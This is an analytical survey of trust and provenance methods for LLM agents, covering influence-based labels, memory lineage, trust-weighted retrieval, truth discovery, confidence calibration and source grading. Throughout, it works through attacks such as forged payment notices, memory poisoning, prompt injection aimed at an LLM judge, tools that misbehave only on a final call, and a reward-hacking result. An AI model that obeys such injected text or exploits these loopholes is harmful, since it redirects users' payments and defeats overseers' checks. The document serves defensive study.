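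In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, a ring of twenty fake identities reached a trust score of 0.998. In another test, with three links from honest agents to fake ones, trust decay held the fakes to 0.714, compared with 1.0 for honest agents. The main defense is a fee of 1,000 satoshis per identity, or $1 at a price of $100,000 per bitcoin. Five fake identities, which reached a score of 0.48, would therefore cost $5, and that would hardly deter someone trying to redirect a $50,000 payment.

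The system has no negative statements because Larsen and Moghaddam want to prevent malicious ones. It therefore can't use distrust, which improved predictions on Epinions.

NostrAgent handles authority with yes-or-no checks, much as X.509 does. An agent that delegates a task signs a list of what the next agent may do, and each list must fit within the one before it. Revoking one list cancels everything further down the chain. But an empty list of resources means "no restriction", so an agent that may pay only one supplier could pass on an empty list and let the next agent pay any supplier. Larsen and Moghaddam advise users who need such limits to state them at every hop.

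### Trust scores from another company

Permissions can pass from one company to another because the recipient can check the signatures. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that trust scores can't pass in the same way. The scores it discusses estimate whether an action matches what the user wanted. That estimate depends on the conversation the first agent read and how that agent weighed the evidence, and the recipient gets neither with the score.

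The receiving agent could accept the score, which someone else assigned by different standards. It could make its own estimate, but it usually lacks the user's original request. Or the first company could send the evidence too, which might expose private conversations. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than none if the recipient trusts it naively. An agent that receives no score has to judge for itself, whereas a number looks like a checked fact. They recommend that a system refuse to act on a score it can't assess.

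No experiment supports this argument, and it depends on the word "naively". A company that tracked a partner's scores could learn how often a 0.9 from that partner turned out well. Bhatia and Neuman would reply that nobody can observe a user's intent, even afterwards, so the scores can't be reliably checked. That is a serious problem for scores about intent but less so for scores about facts. If a partner's agent sends the supplier's new account number with a score of 0.9, the company can eventually find out whether the account was the supplier's. Until it has checked enough cases, it can't tell whether the 0.9 is a measured success rate, a default setting or the result of ten copies of one notice.

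## Weighting each input by its influence on the output

Under the minimum rule, a web page unrelated to a payment can still block it. The weighted rule is meant to avoid this by counting each input according to its influence on the output.

### Why an average is unsafe

The simplest version is a weighted average. If each input has a trust score *t* and a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1, then

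trust = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ

With equal weights, as in the earlier example, nine internal documents at 0.95 keep the average high despite the forged page at 0.10 that supplied the account number. Weighting by influence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent writes a twenty-sentence payment report, with nineteen sentences based on the internal documents and one, containing the account number, based on the forged page. If the weights follow the amount of text, the page gets a weight of 0.05 and the report scores 0.91. That weight reflects the page's small influence on the report as a whole, even though the page determined which account would receive the money.

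A program could instead calculate the weights for the account number alone. With perfect estimates, the forged page would get all the weight and the score would be 0.10. But if the program put only 60% of the weight on the page and spread the rest over the internal documents, the score would be 0.44, more than four times the page's own.

A safer method uses influence only to decide which inputs count, then applies the minimum rule to those. If an agent reads a travel blog and a supplier's contract, and takes the account number from the contract, the blog's low trust label shouldn't affect the payment. If the number came from the blog, that label would apply in full. This reduces label creep, but it requires software that can detect when an input made no difference to the output.

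### Taking the untrusted documents away

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, present a method, developed largely at Microsoft, that tests influence by removing documents:

1. The model answers with all the documents in its context.
2. The program removes the less trusted documents and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
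3. If the answer is still about as likely, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents alone.
4. The program returns the new answer with the label of the remaining documents. If the answer has become much less likely, the original label stays.

Step 2 measures perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives each word or word fragment of the answer. If that mean is 0.9 with all the documents, the perplexity is 1.11. If it falls to 0.8 without the untrusted ones, the perplexity rises by 0.14 to 1.25, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent test. If it falls to 0.5, the perplexity is 2 and the answer stays untrusted.

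Step 3 protects against errors in step 2. If the program wrongly decides that an untrusted page had no influence, the new answer may be worse, but the page's text can't affect it because the model no longer sees the page.

The agent test consisted of 40 handwritten conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. In 20 of them, the assistant could have answered without the untrusted documents. With Llama 2 models from 2023, the method raised the label in 17 of these 20 cases using a small model and 19 using a large one. Asking the models which documents they had used worked in only 9 cases with the small model and 16 with the large one. About 6% of the labels raised with the small model, and 10% of those raised with the large one, were too high. The answers' overlap with the reference answer, scored from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.3 when the model had to do without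 an untrusted document it needed, and by almost nothing otherwise.

A larger test with pairs of real and fake news articles was harder. Of 3,465 questions, 647 had answers that should have received a better label than the minimum rule gave them. The method improved the label in 57% of these cases with the small model and 39% with the large one. Of all the labels it raised, 23% with the small model and 19% with the large one involved dropping an article that the answer needed.

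The method needs extra model calls, and an attacker can make it useless by adding distracting text that keeps the label from rising. The method also raises the label when a trusted source repeats an untrusted claim. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a convenient way for an authority to endorse information. But if a clerk copies the account number from the supplier's web page into an internal document, the program will find that the internal document is enough and treat the number as trusted, although nobody has checked it.

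A payment agent may not need the search. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if a system knows in advance what label it requires, it can retrieve only documents that meet that requirement. Their method is more useful for text whose later uses are unknown, such as an email that people may forward.

### Screening the conversation before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a screener that picks out the relevant parts of the conversation before each message or tool call. The program joins the labels of those parts, hides everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one, and lets the model continue from what remains. If the model then makes a tool call that the policy doesn't allow under the joined label, the program asks the user to confirm it.

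Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge receives the conversation with each part numbered and lists the parts that the next step needs.

The second screener uses attention, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. After the agent drafts its next message, a small open model reads the conversation and the draft. The screener scores each part of the conversation by multiplying the attention it receives by a gradient, which measures how strongly the draft's probability depends on that attention. A small neural network then classifies which parts matter. Zhong and colleagues trained this network on data from 40 AgentDojo tasks, and its accuracy on test data was 81%.

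Needless interruptions were measured on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks, in which the user should have to confirm only tool calls that disclose private data.

| Method | Needless confirmations | Missed confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 11 of 37 (29.7%) | 0 |
| Judge | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |
| Attention | 6 of 37 (16.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 of 37 (51.4%) |

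(The paper swaps the definitions of these two error rates, but its discussion of the results uses them as in the table.) After a missed confirmation, the program hid the private data rather than leaking it, so a flight booking, for example, might fail for lack of a card number.

On AgentDojo without attacks, the judge lowered GPT-4o's task completion by 10% and the attention screener lowered it by 7.4%. Completion was much lower on tasks in the messaging app Slack, at 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. Many of these tasks involve reading a web page and acting on it, so the untrusted text is relevant and no screener should dismiss it. The supplier's account number is also relevant untrusted text, and the payment would still need confirmation.

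Both screeners stopped every attack that violated the policy. However, one test case contained a possible injection in text the user had written, which the system didn't track because it had a trusted label. Running either screener roughly doubled the time and cost. An average banking task took 4.4 seconds without a defense, 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the judge.

If trust labels can be ranked in a single order, the search in Siddiqui and colleagues' method checks each lower label at most once, so it needs no more than five checks with four to six labels. Zhong and colleagues say the method would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for that many labels, but that is true only if the labels can't be ranked.

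### How often the estimates are wrong

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its influence estimator with seven others, including its own version of RTBAS's attention screener. Sightline's estimator also uses attention, but it keeps the values from the model's attention units separate and learns from labeled examples which ones show that the output used an input.

One test of Sightline and the RTBAS screener used prompts with a unique name, word, number or web address planted in them. If the planted item appeared in the output, the input had certainly influenced it. Across four models, Sightline detected all 476 such cases, while RTBAS detected between 42% and 77%, depending on the model.

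Xu and colleagues then tested the methods on prompts from open-source programs. They set each method's threshold so that it missed about 1% of real influences. At that setting, the RTBAS screener dismissed 15% to 29% of the inputs that had no influence, and Sightline dismissed 44% to 66%. But only 12% to 14% of all inputs had no influence, so even Sightline would have removed the labels of fewer than one input in ten. An agent that collects many irrelevant search results might benefit more.

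Removing one input at a time fails when the same content appears twice. If the account number is on a web page and in an email, removing either one doesn't change the output, so neither seems to matter. Xu and colleagues measured how often a method scored a real influence above an irrelevant input, where guessing would give 50%. After they added two copies of the content to the prompt, the rate for removing one input at a time fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, while Sightline's stayed at 99% or above. Siddiqui and colleagues' method mostly avoids this problem because it removes all documents below a given trust level together.

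Gradients are unreliable when the model is almost certain of its answer, because a small change to the input then barely affects the answer's probability, even if a larger one would change the answer. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the better version of one gradient-based method scored 63% to 75% on the same measure, compared with 91% to 96% for Sightline. Models are probably this confident when copying an account number.

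Attention can also mislead. Xu and colleagues proved that a model can give almost no attention to an input even when changing that input would reverse the output. None of the 11,746 real influences they examined in one model had an attention signal that weak, but a weak signal still can't prove that an input had no influence.

In a test on AgentDojo, Sightline removed half of the labels that the minimum rule would have passed on needlessly, with a miss rate of 3.9%. None of the 34 attacks in the test got past a policy that blocked consequential calls with an untrusted label. Sightline drops labels from a tool call that the model wrote after reading the untrusted text, and doesn't generate the call again without that text. A missed influence is therefore a security failure, whereas in the two earlier methods it only makes the answer worse. The 1% miss rate is also an average that assumes new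 cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can create cases that don't.

### Storing influence with each memory

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, estimate influence whenever an agent writes a note to memory. Their system, MemLineage, stores each note with a digital signature, a trust label and a list of its parents, which are the entries in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent has an influence score from 0 to 1. If higher values mean more trust, the rule is

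trust(note) = the lowest trust(*p*) among parents *p* with influence(*p*) > τ

where τ is a threshold. (Ouyang and Hou number their trust levels in the opposite direction, so their formula takes a maximum.) The simplest estimator gives every parent a score of 1, which is the ordinary minimum rule. Another asks a language model to judge how much each parent shaped the note, and a third reads attention, which requires access to the model's internals.

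Ouyang and Hou tested the rule on chains of notes that began with an untrusted source. They replaced the judge with a script that started with a score of 0.9 and multiplied it by 0.7 at each hop, so the fifth score was 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216.

| Hop | Influence score | Label if τ = 0.3 | Label if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | untrusted | untrusted |
| 2 | 0.630 | untrusted | untrusted |
| 3 | 0.441 | untrusted | trusted |
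| 4 | 0.309 | untrusted | trusted |
| 5 | 0.216 | trusted | trusted |

With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth note loses the untrusted label. A higher threshold removes the label sooner, and even a threshold of 0.1 would remove it at the eighth hop. A company that tests only one hop could therefore choose a threshold that is unsafe for longer chains. The scores are invented, so the test shows how the rule behaves when scores decline, but not how quickly a real judge's scores would decline. A real judge might well give a high score to every exact copy of an account number.

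MemLineage also stopped all three of Ouyang and Hou's scripted memory attacks and allowed all four harmless tasks. Signatures alone stopped only one attack, because the agent had properly signed the notes used in the other two. But every parent counted fully in these tests, so the results show the benefit of recording parents, not of estimating their influence. Ouyang and Hou didn't measure how many needless blocks a real judge would prevent.

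In a test of 13 cases with trusted and untrusted text in the same context, a system that blocked every sensitive action completed none of the intended tasks. A system that separately checked whether each argument of a tool call came from a source allowed to supply it completed 9, and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

### When no parent seems to matter

The fifth note in the table becomes trusted because MemLineage treats a note as trusted if none of its parents scores above the threshold, or if it has no recorded parents. Ouyang and Hou chose this default to keep memory useful, and show three ways to exploit it. An agent can store a note without listing the untrusted parent, an attacker can push that parent's score below the threshold while trusted parents score highly, or the text can pass through enough summaries for the scores to fall.

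The alternative is to treat notes without parents as untrusted. In Ouyang and Hou's test of a strict mode, refusing sensitive actions based on such notes closed the first loophole. It also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the note had no parents because the user had directly stored an instruction to send an email. Setting the threshold to zero for recorded parents and lowering it for longer chains closed the other two loopholes without blocking any of the four tasks.

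MemLineage also records who signed each note, so it could trust notes without parents only when the user wrote them. That would fail if an agent wrote under the user's name, as one did in another of Ouyang and Hou's tests when it stored a summary of an untrusted document. I think the strict default is better for payments, since confirming an old reminder takes the user little effort.

A judge that reads attacker-controlled text can itself fall for a prompt injection. For example, a web page could include an instruction to report no influence. Ouyang and Hou put the text in a structured data field, instruct the judge to treat it as data, and limit each parent to 2,000 characters and each request to 20 parents. They acknowledge that some risk remains. The length limit may also create a new problem, because the judge can't see an account number that appears past the cutoff on a long page.

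If an attacker fools RTBAS's judge into calling a web page irrelevant, RTBAS hides the page and the attack fails. But in MemLineage, the same mistake gives the attacker's text a trusted label, because the system keeps the note that the agent has already written.

### Ranking memories by trust

Before a stored claim can influence an answer, the retriever has to select it, and some systems take trust into account at that stage. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Its main formula for ranking memories is a weighted sum:

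score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the query + *w*ₜ × trust

plus some smaller terms. Untrusted memories have a trust value of 0, and ordinary conversations with the user have 0.7.

Karunanidhi added three false memories for each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory. The false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored text. They were plain statements, such as a wrong number of music playlists, and contained no hidden instructions. A prompt-injection filter accepted all 360. Every false memory was correctly labeled untrusted. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

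| Contents of memory | No trust ranking | *w*ₜ = 0.15 | *w*ₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false memories | 85.0% | – | – |
| False memories added | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories and many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| True evidence labeled untrusted, no false memories | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The default trust weight of 0.15 made no statistically significant difference. With a similarity weight of 0.60, a trusted memory could overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.175 (0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60). The false memories had a similarity advantage of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions.

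Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544, which moved most of the false memories down the ranking. The 70.0% in the third row is an upper bound, because the harmless untrusted memories contained no answers and removing them also removed distractions. When the evidence itself was untrusted, the ranking excluded it for all 120 questions. The model then mostly replied that it didn't know, which is at least safer than giving a false answer.

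The same thing could happen if the supplier really changed banks. Suppose the old account number is in a trusted record with a similarity of 0.5 to the agent's query, and the new one is in an untrusted notice with a similarity of 0.9. Ignoring the smaller terms, the default weights give the record 0.405 and the notice 0.54, so the notice ranks first. The higher trust weight gives the record 0.47 and the notice 0.405, so the old number ranks first. A forged notice with the same similarity would get the same scores.

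Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight works well in this formula, and suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that come from untrusted sources. This limit would keep false memories from filling the context without excluding every untrusted source, but Karunanidhi hasn't tested it. It would do little to protect a payment, because a single forged notice within the limit could still supply the wrong account number.

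## Learning reliability from outcomes

The supplier example used made-up reliabilities for the web page and the tools. A company that records which claims turned out to be right can estimate these figures instead. It can also use past outcomes to choose the formula that combines them. These are separate problems, because a company may know how reliable every hop is and still combine the figures badly.

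### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If the company phoned every supplier, it could count how often each source was right. More often, its sources disagree and nobody has checked them. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this situation and tried it on grades that doctors had given the same patients for fitness for anesthesia.

Suppose three sources each state whether a supplier has changed banks, for 100 suppliers. All three agree on 47 of them. Source A disagrees with the other two on 11, source B on 21 and source C on 21. A simple version of the method works like this:

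1. Treat the majority answer for each supplier as correct for now.
2. Count how often each source gave that answer. Here A scores 0.89, and B and C score 0.79.
3. Use these scores to recalculate how likely each answer is, with more weight on the more reliable sources.
4. Recalculate the scores from the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

The scores settle at 0.95 for A and 0.70 for B and C. When A disagrees with the others, its score gives odds of 19 to 1 in its favor (0.95/0.05). B and C together give odds of about 5.4 to 1 against it, or (0.70/0.30)². Dividing the first odds by the second gives 3.5 to 1, so A has a 78% chance of being right in each of the 11 cases where the majority outvoted it.

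This version assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that each source is equally accurate on both. Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a separate error rate for each combination of true and reported answer. A source that misses many real changes but never reports a false one then gets full weight when it reports a change.

The method also assumes that the sources make errors independently. If C copies B, the two always agree, and A agrees with them on about 68 suppliers. The scores then settle at 1.00 for B and C and 0.68 for A, although A is still right 95% of the time and B only 70%.

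Database researchers call this kind of problem truth discovery. In 2008, Xiaoxin Yin and colleagues applied similar circular reasoning to websites, treating a site as reliable if its facts are probably true and a fact as probably true if reliable sites state it. In 2009, Xin Luna Dong and colleagues added a correction for copying. Two sites that share many false values have probably copied, but sites can share true values without copying because both are right. Hadith critics also had no list of correct answers to check against, so they compared narrators' versions with one another.

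Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and other Google researchers published in 2015, separates source reliability from hop fidelity. Google's programs had extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web, and errors could come from the pages or from the extraction programs. A page probably contains a value if several programs extract it, but a value that only one program extracts may be an extraction error. The model estimates both kinds of error together, and the researchers used it to score 119 million pages.

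*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* objects that truth discovery recalculates everything at once, whereas a shared memory has to decide on each new claim as it arrives. A system can avoid this problem by estimating reliabilities in advance. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that estimates reliability by cross-checking sources against one another, then takes a weighted vote among their answers. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, as the number of adversarial sources grows.

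| Method | 1 adversary | 4 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 74.4% | 63.2% | 31.2% |
| RA-RAG | 73.8% | 69.3% | 55.2% |
| Vote weighted by true reliabilities | 75.0% | 69.8% | 55.5% |

The estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones. On a second set of questions, RA-RAG scored 70.1% with seven adversaries, compared with 42.5% for a plain vote.

### Nine out of ten

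A source that was right in 9 of 10 checked cases looks 90% reliable. But a source that is really 70% reliable would do at least that well about 15% of the time. The Wilson lower bound allows for this. If a source was right in a share *p* of *n* cases, the bound is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 out of 10 it gives about 0.60. For 90 out of 100 it gives 0.83, and for 900 out of 1,000 it gives 0.88.

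*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses this bound for high-stakes decisions and keeps a separate record for each agent in each domain. An agent with a long record in coding starts at the neutral 0.5 the first time it makes a medical claim. This stops an agent from using a reputation in one field to overrule a specialist in another, but it makes each sample smaller. An agent that was right in 90 of 100 cases has a bound of 0.83. If those cases are split evenly across ten domains, with 9 of 10 right in each, its bound in each domain is only 0.60.

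The system scores conflicting claims by averaging each claim's recency, its evidence and the agent's learned trust. If two claims score within 0.05 of each other, it keeps both. In a synthetic test, the system settled 58% of cases and got 69% of those right. With trust fixed at 0.5, it settled 33% and got 63% of those right. However, the test's designers had built in differences in reliability. On real rumors from Twitter, learned trust raised accuracy on the settled cases only from 13.6% to 17.7%, and the system left a quarter of the cases open.

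Multiplying lower bounds also gives too pessimistic an estimate, because the hops are unlikely to all be as bad as their records allow. If each of four hops was right in 9 of 10 tests, the product of their lower bounds is 0.13. If the company instead runs the whole chain on ten cases and gets 7 right, the lower bound is 0.40, and this result already reflects any dependence between the hops. Lin and colleagues similarly argue for fitting a confidence estimate to whole runs when enough labeled runs exist.

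### Confidence in a whole run

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) divides methods for estimating an agent's uncertainty into scores for single steps, rules for pooling those scores, and propagation methods, which model how uncertainty passes from step to step. Among the propagation methods, SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation, and UProp separates the uncertainty of the current decision from uncertainty carried over from earlier decisions.

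In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared rules for pooling step scores into one score per run, using agents that called tools over several turns. They tested five models on four sets of 50 to 200 tasks, such as changing an airline booking. They scored each step from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its action. They evaluated the rules by AUROC, the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

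No rule worked everywhere. For one model on telephone-support tasks, averaging over all steps scored 0.725, but using only the first step scored 0.228, much worse than guessing. For another model, taking the minimum scored 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telephone support. Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 were below 0.5. Simplified versions of SAUP averaged at most 0.434 on three of the task sets, compared with 0.53 for the best fixed rule. Many of these differences could be due to chance, since the typical margin of error was about 0.10 either way.

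The model's judgment, after the run, of whether it had succeeded was a somewhat better signal, as was the extent to which three repeat runs chose the same kinds of action. Using the best method of each kind in every test, the model's judgment averaged 0.69 and the repeat runs 0.71, compared with 0.63 for word probabilities. The repeat runs roughly quadruple the computation.

A learned rule can give each signal its own weight. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) turns each run into 48 numbers, such as the model's confidence at the first and last steps and how much it fluctuated in between. A logistic regression, fitted to runs labeled as successes or failures, then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of success. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual success rate.

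| Method | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | HLE (very hard expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the last step | 0.101 | 0.424 | 0.686 |
| Average over all steps | 0.110 | 0.414 | 0.685 |
| Learned rule | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

The HLE result is weaker than it looks. AUROC rose only from 0.604 for the last step to 0.644 for the learned rule, so the rule was hardly better at distinguishing good runs from bad ones. It had probably learned to give nearly every run a low score because the agent fails on most HLE questions. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.752. With only 100 to 400 training runs, the simple formula also had a lower average error than neural networks, which tended to overfit.

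Lin and colleagues tested agents' stated confidence, using four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all stages of the runs also hid the agents' overconfidence in the late stages.

These methods give little evidence of whether a source is right. Bouchard and Chauhan leave out uncertainty about what tools return, and Zhang and colleagues compute their 48 numbers from the model's word probabilities and the structure of the run. An agent that copies a forged account number with high confidence could get a high score from either method.

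### Combining the scores of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, usually a solution to a math problem. Picking the best of several solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one, so researchers have directly compared taking the minimum with taking the product. They tested reasoning steps rather than sources, but the arithmetic is the same.

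The best rule for combining step scores depends on what each score means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that the product or the minimum is reasonable if each score is the probability that its step is correct. But many models learn instead from the share of attempts that reach the right answer when another model continues from that step. The last such score already reflects everything before it, so multiplying all of them counts the same doubts repeatedly. For models trained this way, the last score alone clearly beat the product and the minimum. For models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge, the product and the minimum beat the last score.

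Other comparisons found smaller or mixed differences. *SPARE* (2025) reports that the last score worked best and that the minimum and the product sometimes did worse than a model that judges only the final answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score and the product gave average accuracies of 40.7% and 40.6% with one language model, 24.7% and 23.7% with a second, and 42.1% each with a third. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum and that the maximum did poorly, since one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere.

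The scraper's figure of 0.95 in the supplier example can be ambiguous in the same way. If it is the chance that the scraper preserves the text, it should be multiplied by the page's reliability, 0.60. If it is the chance that the text is right after scraping, it already includes the page's reliability, and multiplying by 0.60 would count the page twice.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested the effect of deleting a step from a solution. If every step scores 0.9, the product of the scores is 0.59 for five steps and 0.66 for four, so deleting a step can raise the score. The geometric mean, which adjusts the product for the number of steps, stays at 0.9. Zheng used seven scoring models and two sets of math problems, with 32 candidate solutions for each problem. Compared with the geometric mean, deleting a step changed which solution was chosen more often by 9.6 percentage points with the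 product, 10.1 with the minimum, and 12.7 with the last step's score.

This instability had little effect on the final answers. With one of the scoring models and no deletions, the product and the geometric mean each picked 447 correct answers out of 500 on the easier problems. On the harder ones, the product picked 372 and the geometric mean 369. They often chose different solutions that reached the same answer. The instability matters more for provenance records, where the product rule already favors tools that log fewer steps.

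How step scores are combined also matters when a model learns to maximize the combined score. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), a model trained on medical questions received either the mean or the minimum of its step scores as a reward. With the mean, the reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the minimum, accuracy improved, because extra high-scoring steps can't offset a bad one.

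None of these comparisons includes a learned formula for combining the step scores, so they don't show whether fitting one would beat the fixed rules.

### How models weigh sources when no rule is imposed

An agent without an explicit trust rule still has to choose between conflicting sources, and its model learned habits for doing so in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and companies, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

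Repetition overrode this ranking. When the claim from a social media account appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over the government's, even though both copies came from the same account. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. When two different accounts made the claim in separate tables, the shift was 34 points, but it was only 6 when both accounts were named above a single table. The models apparently responded to the repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79%.

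*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested which sources models prefer by attaching the names of real sources to equivalent content. Some preferences were sensible. The models chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the name was written. One model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one.

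*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such habits hurt users. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. Song and colleagues compared pairs of results in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. In cases where the model picked exactly one of the two, it picked the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a site it favored and the better one came from a site it avoided. The rate was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

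Hiding the sites' names weakened the preference. Song and colleagues also created such a preference by training a model on examples in which the better item usually came from the same site. The model had, in a sense, learned reliability from outcomes, but it then applied what it had learned to items for which the pattern did not hold. Supplying missing details about the items reduced the effect.

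### When past outcomes mislead

A reliability estimate learned under one set of conditions may not hold under others. When Zhang and colleagues trained their rule on a multiple-choice test and applied it to HLE, its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 when they trained it on HLE itself. AUROC was almost the same, at 0.645 and 0.644. The rule could still rank the runs about as well, but its probabilities were far too high or too low, so a fixed threshold for allowing payments would no longer have corresponded to the same chance of success. More varied training reduced the error on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where a version trained on seven other question sets had an error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA.

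Many sources also have no useful record. A supplier might change banks once in ten years, so the company can't learn how often that supplier's notices about new accounts are right. The company can group these notices with similar ones from other suppliers, as in the invented 0.60 figure, but a forger can imitate whichever group has the best record.

Often nobody learns the outcome. If the company rejects a notice and never follows it up, a correct notice looks the same in its records as a forged one. A source that starts badly may never get a chance to improve its score. Automated judges can fill in missing outcomes, but they make errors. Zhang and colleagues labeled their runs with a language model that agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. Labels of that quality can't reliably distinguish a chain that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. *Deterministic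 Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a system that updates trust only after an outside check. The paper warns that anyone who can influence the checks can influence what the system learns.

A dishonest source can also build up trust in order to exploit it. A payment tool that has handled 300 small invoices correctly has a very high Wilson bound, but that bound applies only if the next invoice is like the last 300. The tool's owner may be waiting for a $50,000 invoice before cheating. Keeping a separate record for large payments would help, because the tool's success with small ones wouldn't count toward it.

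*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,970 episodes built around this problem. In each, an agent tries out a tool three times and then proposes a final call. The harmful tools have the same interface as the harmless ones and do damage only if the final call meets a hidden condition. One search tool, for example, does damage when the agent exports recent results with cross-checking and citations switched off. The paper's defense, VISTA-Guard, summarizes the trial calls and the proposed final call in a fixed set of fields, and a language model trained on labeled episodes estimates the risk.

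| Defense | Harmful calls allowed | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard (best of six models) | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Simple word-frequency classifier, same fields | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Keyword filter | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing safeguards | 100% | 0% |

On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard allowed 2.4% of the harmful calls but rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones.

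These results depend on harmful tools showing warning signs during the trial. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three trial calls had reported a mismatch in the data before the agent tried to export a shared document. If a tool behaved perfectly until the final call, a defense would have only that call as evidence. When Yan and colleagues trained one of their models on the final call alone, it caught 95.5% of the harmful calls but also rejected 89% of the harmless ones.

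## Grading sources and reports in intelligence work and hadith criticism

Intelligence officers often have to use a report before anyone can verify it, and many of their sources have no useful record. NATO members and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) grade such reports with the Admiralty code. Ewen Montagu, a British naval intelligence officer in the Second World War, credited the code to his director, John Godfrey.

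### A letter and a number

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's past reports. The number depends on how well the report fits what else the officer knows, and officers are supposed to judge it without regard to the letter. A trusted informant with an implausible story gets A5, and a known liar whose story others confirm gets E1.

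A single score loses this distinction. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely reports with various ratings were to be true. Their average estimates were 0.38 for A5, 0.40 for E3 and 0.42 for C4. Despite these similar scores, an officer would go back to the informant behind an A5 report and ask how they know, but would need another source for an E3 report because asking the same person again is of little use.

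The code also separates an unknown source from a bad one, which the product rule can't do. A supplier's website that the company has never dealt with would be graded F, while one that has carried forged notices would be graded E, so the company could investigate the first and ignore the second.

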